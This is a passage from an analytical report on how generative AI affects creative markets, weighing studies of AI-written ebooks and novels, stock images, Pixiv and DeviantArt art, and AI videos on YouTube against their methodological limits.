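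The size of the improvement is uncertain. Across all the ranks studied, tripling releases raises use at a given rank nearly sixfold when use is measured by projected ratings, but only about twofold when it is measured by unadjusted ratings, which leave out books that nobody has rated.

The January version found no improvement in the top 100, and the May revision reports none in the top 200. The finding may not have changed, because the May revision estimates a single effect for ranks 1 to 200 and so can't show whether ranks 101 to 200 improved.

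The average category released about 4,700 books a month over the six years, so a sample of 160 would include about seven of the top 200 and would miss the month's most popular book 97 percent of the time. For the January version, the researchers also deliberately sampled books at certain ranks, from 1st to 1,200th, and got very similar results. The finding is reasonable evidence about the top 200 as a group, but weak evidence about the most popular book.

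Justified Posteriors' podcast episode about this research, *The Economics of Book Slop*, calls the extra attempts that cheap tools allow "shots on goal". By the end of 2025, these attempts had produced more middling successes but no clear increase in big ones.

### AI text in the previews

Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through a detector from the company Pangram, because comparing categories can't show which books AI wrote. They counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. Only 5 percent of the previews contained both human and AI text. A book with a human opening and AI chapters later would count as human.

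The detector found almost no AI in books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that false alarms are rare. Multiplying the yearly totals by the AI shares gives the number of books of each kind.

| Year of release | New ebooks | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | almost none | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
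| 2025 | 3.08 million | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

Books with AI text account for about nine tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that AI caused the influx, although some of these authors might have written a book without AI. Similarly, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'They're likely to get squeezed'* that Originality.AI, which sells another AI detector, flagged 63 percent of more than 2,000 religious titles published on Amazon over a year.

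Books without AI text also kept their readers. Their average number of ratings, projected to six years, stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, as did the number of these books at each level of popularity. No AI books reached the highest levels in 2023, but some had by 2025.

AI books are also less popular on average by other measures. Their star ratings are 0.2 lower than those of other books in the same category and month, and their sales ranks are worse. But much of the difference comes from which authors use AI. In the eight smaller categories where Reimers and Waldfogel could follow authors, AI books from 2025 had 78 percent fewer ratings than other books. When they compared books by the same author, the gap was 29 percent.

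Authors who were successful before 2023 use AI less than others. If more of them start using it, AI books could win many more top places even if the models stop improving.

### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel projected that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus from books by a quarter to a half. In their May revision, they estimated a gain of 7 percent for 2025, and in the newest abstract they describe the gain only as modest.

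Both versions use a model in which readers choose among the available books or choose none. When new books attract a small part of all the reading people could do, the model is approximately

surplus ∝ A^(1 − σ)

where A is the combined appeal of the books and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable readers find them. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, an estimate from their earlier research. Tripling the number of equally appealing books then multiplies surplus by 3^0.557, or 1.84. It doesn't triple, because many of the added books would replace one that the reader would have enjoyed almost as much.

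The January version compared a world in which all books came from the 2020–2022 market with one in which all came from the 2023–2025 market. NBER, which issued the paper, gives an intermediate set of estimates in its summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026).

| Number of books in the AI-era market | January version | NBER summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2020–2022 | −13% | −13% |
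| Actual rise, from 3.6 million to 6.7 million | +21% | about +5% |
| Double the 2020–2022 number | +24% | not given |
| Triple the 2020–2022 number | +53% | about +10% |

The May revision makes a narrower estimate of how much more surplus readers got from all of a year's new books than they would have got from only those without AI text. The estimated gains are 0.44 percent for 2023, 3.26 percent for 2024 and 7.23 percent for 2025. A projection for a world where AI-era publishing has replaced the entire back catalogue should be larger than the gain from one year's actual AI books.

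The January method also had a flaw that became clear from the detector's results. To triple the number of books, Reimers and Waldfogel drew at random from everything released between 2023 and 2025, and about 60 percent of those books contained no AI text. The hypothetical market of 10.8 million books therefore included about 6.5 million without AI text, although only 4 million such books came out in those three years. Much of the projected gain came from these extra human-written books.

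Neither point explains why the NBER figures are lower for the same scenarios. The summary gives no reason, and its numbers don't fit the model well. If the AI-era market loses 13 percent at the old number of books, 3.6 million, raising the number to 6.7 million should produce a gain of around 20 percent, not 5. The summary may combine results from two drafts.

The 7 percent estimate is the better guide to 2025, but it rises to 9.8 percent if σ is 0.25 and falls to 3.2 percent if σ is 0.75. It does not predict later years, because both the number and the popularity of AI books were still growing.

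By the same formula, AI books must have attracted about 12 percent of all use of 2025's new books to raise surplus by 7.23 percent, compared with about 6 percent in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2023. Under the model, somewhat more than half of this use was extra reading, and the rest came from the year's other new books, which lost about 5 percent of their use (3 to 9 percent with the alternative values of σ). Reimers and Waldfogel did not observe this loss, which follows from the model's assumptions, but it means that even the favourable study is consistent with some harm to human authors.

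### Daily sales of 14,419 novels

The genre-fiction study covers self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, with sales up to June 2026. The researchers excluded any book whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, which removed books with practically no sales. They then drew 15,000 of the remaining books at random, in proportion to the size of each genre. Of these, 14,419 had usable sales data.

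The researchers ran the full text of every novel through Pangram's detector, chapter by chapter. A novel has "substantial" AI text if the detector flags more than 25 percent of its passages, and "no AI text" only if it flags none, so a single false alarm removes a human-written novel from that group. None of the books included a disclosure to buyers about AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content but doesn't pass this on to customers, so the results describe readers who mostly didn't know whether a book contained AI text.

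To compare books fairly, the researchers counted each novel's preorders and its sales in the first 90 days after release. Novels with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of titles and 12.1 percent of these sales. The researchers also compared sales at several cutoffs for the amount of AI text.

| AI share of the text | Share of titles | Share of launch sales | Sales per title, relative to the average |
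|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 75.1% | 83.9% | 1.12 |
| 10% to 25% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.82 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Novels that are mostly AI-generated sold about half as many copies as the average title, while those with less AI-generated text came fairly close to the average. The difference may reflect who wrote them, since an experienced novelist is probably more likely to use AI for a few chapters than for a whole book.

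Readers spent $643,000 on the top-earning AI novel in its first year and at least $220,000 on each of the top fifteen. These amounts include Amazon's share.

The AI share of titles is much lower here than in the other study, where it passed half in 2025. The novels span more than three years, including 2023, when AI was less common. The sample also leaves out books that never sold, as well as travel guides and other nonfiction, where AI has spread furthest.

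### Falling revenue per book

Over the study period, the number of novels with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average revenue of those novels fell by more than half. Rogelberg reports this as evidence that AI books have reduced human authors' earnings.

These two figures can't support that conclusion, because the study includes only books released since January 2023. Its first quarter contains only new books, while later quarters also contain older ones that are still selling. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter, $500 in its second and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 novels earn an average of $1,000. By the thirteenth, 1,300 novels are selling and they earn an average of $200. Revenue per selling book has fallen by 80 percent, even though each new novel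 earns as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

The study also covered thirteen quarters of releases. If the same number of books came out each quarter and every book kept selling, the number of selling titles would still grow 13-fold. Only the part of the 19.2-fold rise beyond that would require more releases per quarter.

Comparing release cohorts avoids this problem because it measures every novel over the same launch period. Between the 2023 and 2025 cohorts, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres overall, and in seven of eight among novels with no AI text. The decline among novels with no AI text is the study's most important finding, because poorly selling AI books can't lower an average that excludes them.

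The average for novels without AI text could still have fallen for other reasons. More beginners may be publishing human-written novels. Authors can also leave the group by adopting AI. If three novelists earn $9,000, $3,000 and $3,000, their average is $5,000. If the highest earner starts using AI, the group's average falls to $3,000, although nobody earns less. In practice, Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to use AI, so their departure may instead raise the group's average and hide some of the losses.

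The researchers don't think a general decline in the market explains the result. Revenue per book fell most where AI had spread most, and it rose in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI arrived last and spread least. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only eight genres, and readers' tastes may have moved towards fantasy for unrelated reasons. The researchers describe their comparisons as associations, not proof of cause.

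Two of them told Rogelberg how the harm might happen. Paramveer Dhillon said that most AI books are low quality, but some are good enough to rank highly, which reduces everyone else's revenue. Tuhin Chakrabarty pointed to Amazon's lists of related books. When many AI titles match the same keywords, a little-known author's novel may no longer appear beside similar books. If so, an AI book could reduce another author's sales even if it doesn't sell well itself. The sales data don't show which books Amazon displayed, so they can't be used to test this.

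The cause also matters in court. In a copyright case that authors brought against Meta, Judge Chhabria asked how much AI-generated books reduce sales of the books they compete with. The cohort comparison shows that novels without AI text earned less at launch in most genres, but not how much of the fall was due to AI.

### Who holds the top places

Novels with substantial AI text made up 10 percent of the best-selling 5 percent of titles, half their share of all titles. They did better over time, and by the end of the study they made up 31 percent of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genre.

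These percentages aren't directly comparable because the first covers the whole study period, while the second covers only its end, when more new novels contained AI text. The AI share of releases may have been above 31 percent by then, in which case an AI novel would still have had worse odds of entering than other novels.

The "top 25" are the 25 best-ranked novels in the researchers' sample, not on Amazon as a whole. The sample leaves out most self-published novels and everything released before 2023. If it contained one in ten of a genre's novels, its 25th book would be roughly the 250th in the full group. The list therefore reflects fairly successful self-published novels rather than the bestsellers that most readers would recognise.

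The top 25 was also much easier to enter at first. Science fiction makes up 3.1 percent of the sample, or about 450 novels. Spread evenly over thirteen quarters, that is about 35 per quarter, so most of the novels available in early 2023 would have been in the top 25. By 2026, hundreds of novels were eligible for the same 25 places.

Novels with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 in the months and genres where AI novels were rarest, and about 63 percent where AI novels were most common. Some of this difference must come from changes in how authors write rather than in which authors succeed. If a novelist already in the top 25 uses AI for the next book and it sells equally well, the share held by novels with no AI text falls even though no author has lost a place.

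Novels without AI text also had a smaller lead over AI novels in share of sales, by 8.5 percentage points, in genres where more books belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each book, so they risk only their time when they try an unknown author. But the data don't separate subscribers' reading from ordinary purchases, and the comparison covers only a handful of genres.

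Despite these objections, the trend in the top 25 still shows that AI novels have come to rank regularly near the top of new self-published fiction. It is much less certain how many human authors they displaced.

### Odds and concentration

The average category had about 3,600 new ebooks a month in 2022 and 8,500 in 2025. A book's average odds of a rank hit, meaning a place in its category's monthly top 200, therefore fell from 5.6 percent to 2.3 percent. If a threshold hit means reaching the level of use that top-200 books used to reach, the odds of one fell by a similar proportion, because use in the top 200 didn't clearly rise when releases tripled.

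These averages combine two very different groups, books with AI text and books without it. Books without AI text were about as numerous and popular in 2025 as before, so their odds changed much less. If the chance of a top place were proportional to average use, AI books would take about 12 percent of the places, and the odds of other books would be about 12 percent lower than without AI. The actual drop may be smaller, because AI books are scarcer at the top than in the middle.

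In the genre-fiction study, about 2.5 percent of novels with substantial AI text reached the best-selling 5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. This gap is narrower than the gap in AI use among all ebooks, partly because the study leaves out books that never sold. Leaving them out also makes everyone's odds look better than they are. If 50 of 1,000 novels that sold are hits, the odds are 1 in 20, but if another 1,000 never sold, the odds for a writer starting out are 1 in 40.

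Ratings were already very concentrated. Figures in the January version imply that the most popular tenth of books in each category and month received about 90 percent of all ratings. Since then, use of lower-ranked books has risen while use of the top 200 has not clearly changed, so the share of use going to a fixed number of top books has probably fallen a little.

The genre-fiction results measure AI's share of sales, not how concentrated sales are among a few books. AI novels could go from 5 to 30 percent of sales while the ten best-selling novels kept the same share of the market.

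### Turnover and randomness

Neither study tests whether success has become harder to predict. The closest measure is turnover in the genre-fiction study's top 25. The researchers calculated what fraction of the top novels without AI text kept their places from one quarter to the next, and what fraction of new entrants had substantial AI text.

High turnover doesn't require much luck. Suppose four famous romance writers each publish one novel a year, in different quarters, and every new novel debuts at number one. The leader would change every three months, but anyone with the publishers' schedules could predict the next one. Novels usually sell best soon after release, so a list based on recent sales would turn over even without luck.

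Luck can also play a large part in success even when turnover is low. In the earlier example of two equally good songs, the leader usually stayed ahead, although nobody could have predicted before release which song would lead.

The number of eligible novels also grew throughout the study, so more books were competing to replace each incumbent. That would raise turnover without making any single book's sales less predictable. The AI share of new entrants shows what kind of book got in, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted it.

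Researchers could instead use these sales records for the prediction test described earlier, comparing novels released in 2023 with novels released in 2025.

Some indirect evidence suggests that information available before release still helps predict a book's success. Knowing that a book contains AI text lowers its expected use considerably, and knowing the author helps prediction even more. A million books that will predictably find few readers may even have made success easier to forecast across the whole market, as the four unsellable books did in the earlier example, though not among serious contenders.

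The genre-fiction researchers also found that AI novels with a larger share of rare phrases tended to earn more. They searched the top-earning novels for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a very large collection of web pages. These phrases covered 41.6 percent of the words in the top AI novels, 37.2 percent in the top novels without AI text and 19.1 percent in novels recognised by major literary prizes. Among the AI novels, tenfold higher earnings were associated with coverage 7.6 percentage points higher.

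If this held for new releases, success among AI novels would be slightly more predictable. But the researchers examined only books that had already sold well, and the difference between AI novels and others in how strongly coverage rises with revenue could be due to chance. The measure also doesn't show that any novel copied a particular book.

### Whether the studies conflict about the top

The findings about the top of the market are compatible because Reimers and Waldfogel measure how popular the book at a given rank is, while the genre-fiction study identifies which kind of book holds that rank. Suppose a human-written novel that sells 4,900 copies is 25th in its genre, and an AI novel that sells 5,000 pushes it to 26th. Sales at rank 25 rise by only 100 copies, but an AI novel now holds that rank. The genre-fiction data also include novels released in early 2026, when AI books may have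 been better than those in the other study.

The two studies differ more on books without AI text. Use of these books looks stable in Reimers and Waldfogel's study, while their launch revenue falls in seven of eight genres in the other. This is possibly because Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of ratings, which mostly reflects ordinary books, whereas average revenue depends heavily on the biggest sellers. Suppose nine novels earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $91,000. If the tenth falls to $41,000, average revenue drops by half, from $10,000 to $5,000, even though the other nine novels earn the same as before.

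The difference may also come from genre, since fiction is only part of what Amazon sells. And ratings are such a loose measure of sales that they could easily fail to show the 5 percent loss the surplus model implies for 2025.

If both results are right, AI has so far done little harm to the typical human-written book, which had few readers to lose, and more to self-published novelists who were selling well. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same authors' sales before and after AI arrived, but the genre-fiction records don't allow one because they begin in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already available.

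## Video, games and images on creator platforms

Image platforms have records from before AI arrived and a group of similar works that AI barely affected, both of which the book data lack. AI images compete with human work on much more equal terms than AI songs do on Deezer, and human artists seem to have lost some of their audience. YouTube is harder to judge because nobody outside the company knows what share of new videos AI produces.

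### A marketplace that let AI into some markets

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines a company that sells subscriptions to almost half a billion stock images and videos. In December 2022, the company announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. It still forbade AI in pictures that feature real brands.

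Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market. They compared more than 1,400 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand keywords, before and after the change. If new images doubled under ordinary keywords and rose by 10 percent under brand keywords, the estimated effect of AI would be a rise of 82 percent (2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.82). *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised estimates from the same project.

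| Effect of allowing AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, sales of images made without AI fell further than the number of those images, so sales per image fell by about 15 percent. The 2025 version also measures the odds of a hit directly, using the lowest possible threshold, a single sale. Before the change, about 24 percent of new images under ordinary keywords sold at least once. AI lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points, or a fifth.

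Demand grew too. In the earlier formula, where total attention is proportional to s^g, these estimates put g at about 0.5 (2025) or 0.7 (2026), compared with at most 0.25 in the preferred estimate for downloaded songs. New images can meet needs that the old ones didn't, since a buyer who needs a picture of road rage can't use one of a sunset.

By the same estimates, an AI image was 0.7 to 0.9 times as likely to sell as one made without AI (w in the earlier notation). But Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, and they assumed that any sale came in the image's first month. When they spread sales over later months, the estimated rise in total sales fell from 48 to 13 percent, which would reduce g to about 0.16 and w to about 0.4.

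In this market, an early lucky sale is unlikely to lead to many more sales of the same image, because buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used and search results aren't personalised. Most images sell once at most, and 73 percent have never sold. Early sales may help the artist for longer, because the site reportedly ranks images higher if their maker has sold well before.

Goldberg and Lam measured concentration among artists by squaring each artist's percentage share of sales and adding up the squares. Ten artists with equal sales score 1,000, and five score 2,000. AI caused no clear change in the overall score, so although the average image's odds fell, a few artists did not take over the whole market. Among images made without AI, the score rose by 539 from an average of about 1,400.

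The 2025 version warns that small, specialised markets are particularly at risk, but its results are mixed. AI raised production most in small markets, while production without AI fell less there (13 percent) than in large markets (25 percent). However, the chance of selling an image made without AI fell more in small markets, by 7.2 percentage points compared with 4.2 in large ones.

The finding that AI increased variety also needs qualifying. According to Goldberg's revised abstract, AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, while artists who don't use AI have moved into niches.

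### Human artists on Pixiv and DeviantArt

Pixiv is a site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On October 3, 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics, whose characters have to look the same in every panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the generator's effect, with comics as the comparison group.

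Bookmarks per human illustration fell by 28.5 to 32.4 percent relative to comics. The formula for the effective pool predicts a smaller loss. With AI at 22 percent of new illustrations, there were about 0.28 AI works for each human one. Among established creators, recent AI illustrations drew 63 bookmarks a month and human ones 75, so w was about 0.84. The predicted fall is

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 0.28 × 0.84), or 19 percent

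Some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, which would exaggerate the measured loss. The two groups had also begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, perhaps because of an unusually large comics fair in August. But bookmarks fell most for the games and series that attracted the most AI images, which supports the view that competition caused much of the loss.

Illustrators responded by posting 10.1 percent less than comic artists did. The most prolific 1 percent cut back by about 15 percent, while the least prolific half posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI helps less experienced artists with sketches and details. The illustrators most exposed to AI also avoided tags common on AI images and spread their work over more series.

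Fewer than 1 in 200 established illustrators switched to AI. Newcomers posted about 90 percent of the AI illustrations. They posted 15.3 works a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Even if each work by a newcomer drew a quarter as many bookmarks as one by an established illustrator, the newcomer would collect more than twice as many bookmarks a month.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) examined DeviantArt, an older and broader art site. In November 2022 the site introduced its own image generator and, by default, let it train on members' art. DeviantArt reversed that default two days later, but many artists were already angry. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, none of whom used AI. The digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works after the launch.

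Digital artists who also used Instagram showed no clear fall in posts there, so Lin concludes that they were keeping work away from DeviantArt because of copyright worries. Lost attention doesn't seem to explain the drop on DeviantArt. An artist can therefore leave a platform even if the odds of a hit there haven't changed. The same may have happened in the stock-image market, where production fell by 11 percent after the announcement and before the policy took effect.

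Lin's main estimate is that favourites per work fell by 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a 21 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. Another method, which gives more weight to very popular works, shows a 22 percent fall. Lin attributes the larger fall to a few superstar works and prefers the first method. The first method is sensible for studying a typical artist, but a study of hits has to account for superstar works. Every artist in the sample had been featured in DeviantArt's daily selection before 2021, so the results are weak evidence about beginners.

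### How many videos YouTube has, and who watches them

*The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) describes a way to estimate the number of videos on YouTube by guessing web addresses at random. There are 18.4 quintillion possible addresses, so if one guess in 1.2 billion finds a video, YouTube has about 15 billion videos. The figures for 2020 to 2022 below come from a summary of related research on societas.online.

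| Date | Public videos |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.3 billion |
| 2021 | 7.3 billion |
| 2022 | 9.9 billion |
| Mid-2024 | about 15 billion |
| YouTube's 20th anniversary, 2025 | 19.4 billion |

The total grew by roughly a third each year, with no clear jump when AI tools arrived. But more capable video generators have appeared since the last count, and the mix of people uploading could have changed even while growth stayed steady.

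The median video has 41 views. About 4 percent have no views, and another 4 percent have more than 10,000. Likes are even more concentrated, with 0.08 percent of videos receiving 55 percent of them.

These odds understate the chances of somebody trying to build an audience, because many uploaders aren't trying to. Zuckerman and McGrady watched random videos and found classified ads, homework, family birthdays and meetings of apartment owners. If half of all uploaders want no wider audience and never pass 10,000 views, the odds for the rest would be 1 in 12 or 13. The sample also mixes videos uploaded last week with videos from 2008, so it doesn't compare the odds for different upload years.

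Recorded views have grown quickly. TVREV's *Tube Trends*, using figures from the data company Tubular Labs, reports that videos under a minute long received 24.5 trillion views in 2023, or 66 percent of the total, and 41.5 trillion in 2025, or 77 percent. These figures imply that longer videos received about 12.5 trillion views in both years, so all the growth was in short videos.

But YouTube has changed how it counts views of Shorts, its vertical short-video format. Since March 31, 2025, it has counted every play or replay, with no minimum watch time, according to Elite Content Marketer's *YouTube Statistics*. The same page reports more than 200 billion daily views for Shorts in June 2025. That rate comes to more than 73 trillion a year, so Tubular must cover only some of the views or count them differently.

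Net Influencer's *YouTube views are rising but watch time and ad revenue are falling* reports that views of Shorts from 71,177 accounts rose 127 percent between February 2025 and February 2026, while the average view shrank from about 48 seconds to 16. Together, these figures suggest that people spent roughly a quarter less time watching these Shorts. A creator can now pass a million views with a smaller real audience, so more videos reaching that mark wouldn't show that success had become easier.

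### AI videos in the feed

The best-known figures on AI videos come from Kapwing, a video-editing company. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) reports that Kapwing examined 15,000 leading channels, the top 100 in every country, and found 278 that showed only low-quality AI videos. Together, these channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. Kapwing also opened a new account, where 104 of the first 500 videos shown were AI-made.

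AI videos made up 21 percent of one new account's feed, but the 278 channels' lifetime views equal only about 0.15 percent of the views that Tubular counted for short videos in 2025 alone. Counting smaller AI channels and channels that mix AI with other footage would raise that share. A new account has no viewing history, so its feed may look quite different from an established user's.

We can't tell from the feed whether AI videos are more likely to be recommended than other videos unless we know their share of uploads. If AI videos were 10 percent of new videos and got 21 percent of recommendations, each would have about 2.4 times another video's chance of being recommended. If they were half of new videos and got the same share of recommendations, each would have about a quarter of another video's chance.

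Earnings are concentrated among a few AI channels. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* puts the ten highest earners at $33.6 million a year, or 29 percent of the estimated total for all 278 channels. The others average about $310,000 each. That average doesn't indicate what a beginner is likely to earn, because Kapwing drew its sample from channels that had already succeeded.

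Dividing the 278 channels by the number of channels that used YouTube's AI tools would not give a reliable success rate. YouTube's chief executive said that more than a million channels used those tools in December 2025, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). That figure presumably includes channels that used AI for only part of a video, and it leaves out channels that used other companies' tools.

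AI channels make up a larger share of rankings by growth than of rankings by size. RMIT's *The Repost #08* (2025) cites a Guardian analysis which found that, in August 2025, nearly 10 percent of the fastest-growing channels contained only AI videos. In Kapwing's list of the biggest channels, the share was 1.9 percent. New channels do better in rankings by growth, and some of them fade quickly.

### YouTube's rules on mass production

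YouTube permits AI videos but restricts which of them can earn money (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). In July 2026 the company said a channel would lose its advertising income if it uploaded any of three kinds of content in bulk: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, 2026, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*). YouTube said it was clarifying old rules, not adding new ones (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*).

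Losing advertising income should discourage people from mass-producing videos, but their existing videos can stay in the feed and compete for attention. Deleting a channel removes its videos from the feed. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views by June 2026. Even if Kapwing had counted all 16 channels, they would account for only about 7 percent of its 63 billion views.

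YouTube was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify AI slop. Some creators who don't show their faces in their videos complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. A rule meant to remove weak competitors could lower these creators' odds of a hit. In December 2026, YouTube was reportedly planning to stop paying for AI-generated music as well (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*).

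### Music videos made with AI

Jiaming Jiang of Carnegie Mellon University followed creators of music videos on a popular Chinese platform as some of them adopted AI. Creators who had drawn few views before adopting AI made more videos afterwards, while those who had drawn many made fewer. Only the most successful group clearly gained popularity. *How Does GenAI Influence Creators?*, Miller's summary of the study, gives the direction of these results but not their size.

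That group also gained views on the videos it made without AI. It tended to use AI in more varied and complex ways, such as synthesising voices. AI videos drew slightly fewer views than others overall, mainly because of those made by the less successful creators.

This is the opposite of the levelling that Doshi and Hauser found in short stories, and it would lower the luck share instead of raising it. But Jiang defines ability by earlier views, which already reflect luck and an existing audience. A famous singer's AI experiment might do well because the singer already had fans. Creators also chose whether to adopt AI, and those who expected to benefit may have been more willing to try it.

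### Games and live streams

Steam, the largest shop for PC games, charges developers $100 to list a game. This fee is part of P in the entry rule, and it deters people who expect to earn almost nothing from a release. Uploading another Kindle book or YouTube video is free.

Since January 2024, Steam has also asked developers to disclose their use of generative AI. The same label can cover a game with a few AI-generated background posters and one in which nearly everything was generated. The number of labelled games is therefore a poor guide to how many games exist only because of AI.

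Anyone who knows how many games Steam released in a year can calculate a game's average odds of reaching its top 100. The odds of earning back a budget are harder to calculate because they depend on each game's costs and sales, which are mostly private. Outsiders often estimate sales from the number of reviews, a method with the same weakness as using ratings for books.

In October 2021 a leak revealed what Twitch, a live video site, had paid individual streamers since 2019. The list omits everyone who streamed and earned nothing, so it can show how concentrated earnings were among paid streamers, but not a beginner's odds of becoming one. The figures also predate today's generative AI and leave out sponsorships and donations made outside Twitch.

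### Feeds that test new works

Twitch has traditionally listed the channels for each game by current number of viewers, so a newcomer with no viewers starts at the bottom of a long page. A sales ranking has the same effect. A feed can instead show a new video to a small group, then to more people if that group responds well. This gives a maker with no existing audience a chance.

When a feed tests a new video on a group of viewers, the amount of luck this adds depends on the size of the group. Suppose 5 percent of new videos are strong, and 10 percent of viewers finish a strong video while 5 percent finish a weak one. The feed promotes a video if enough test viewers finish it.

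| Test viewers | Finishes needed | Strong videos promoted | Weak videos promoted | Strong share of promoted videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 30% | 0.4% | 78% |
| 20 | 3 | 32% | 8% | 18% |

If the number of videos grows fivefold and the total number of test views stays the same, each video gets 20 test viewers instead of 100. Strong videos still have about the same odds of promotion, but most promoted videos are now weak ones that got through by chance.

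A second test can correct this. If videos that pass with 20 viewers must then pass with 100 new viewers, 94 percent of those promoted are strong. However, fewer than 1 in 10 strong videos pass both rounds, and luck alone decides which. Viewers would see mostly good videos and might think the feed was fair, even though most people who made equally good videos had failed. Lowering the pass marks would let through more strong videos, but also more weak ones.

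YouTube could run larger tests with a small share of its views. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, people add more than 5 billion public videos a year. Showing each of them to 100 people would take about 530 billion views, or roughly 1 percent of the annual total implied by Tubular's figures. The median public video has 41 views, so at least half have never reached 100. Many of their makers wouldn't want strangers to watch, but those who do could get a fairer test.
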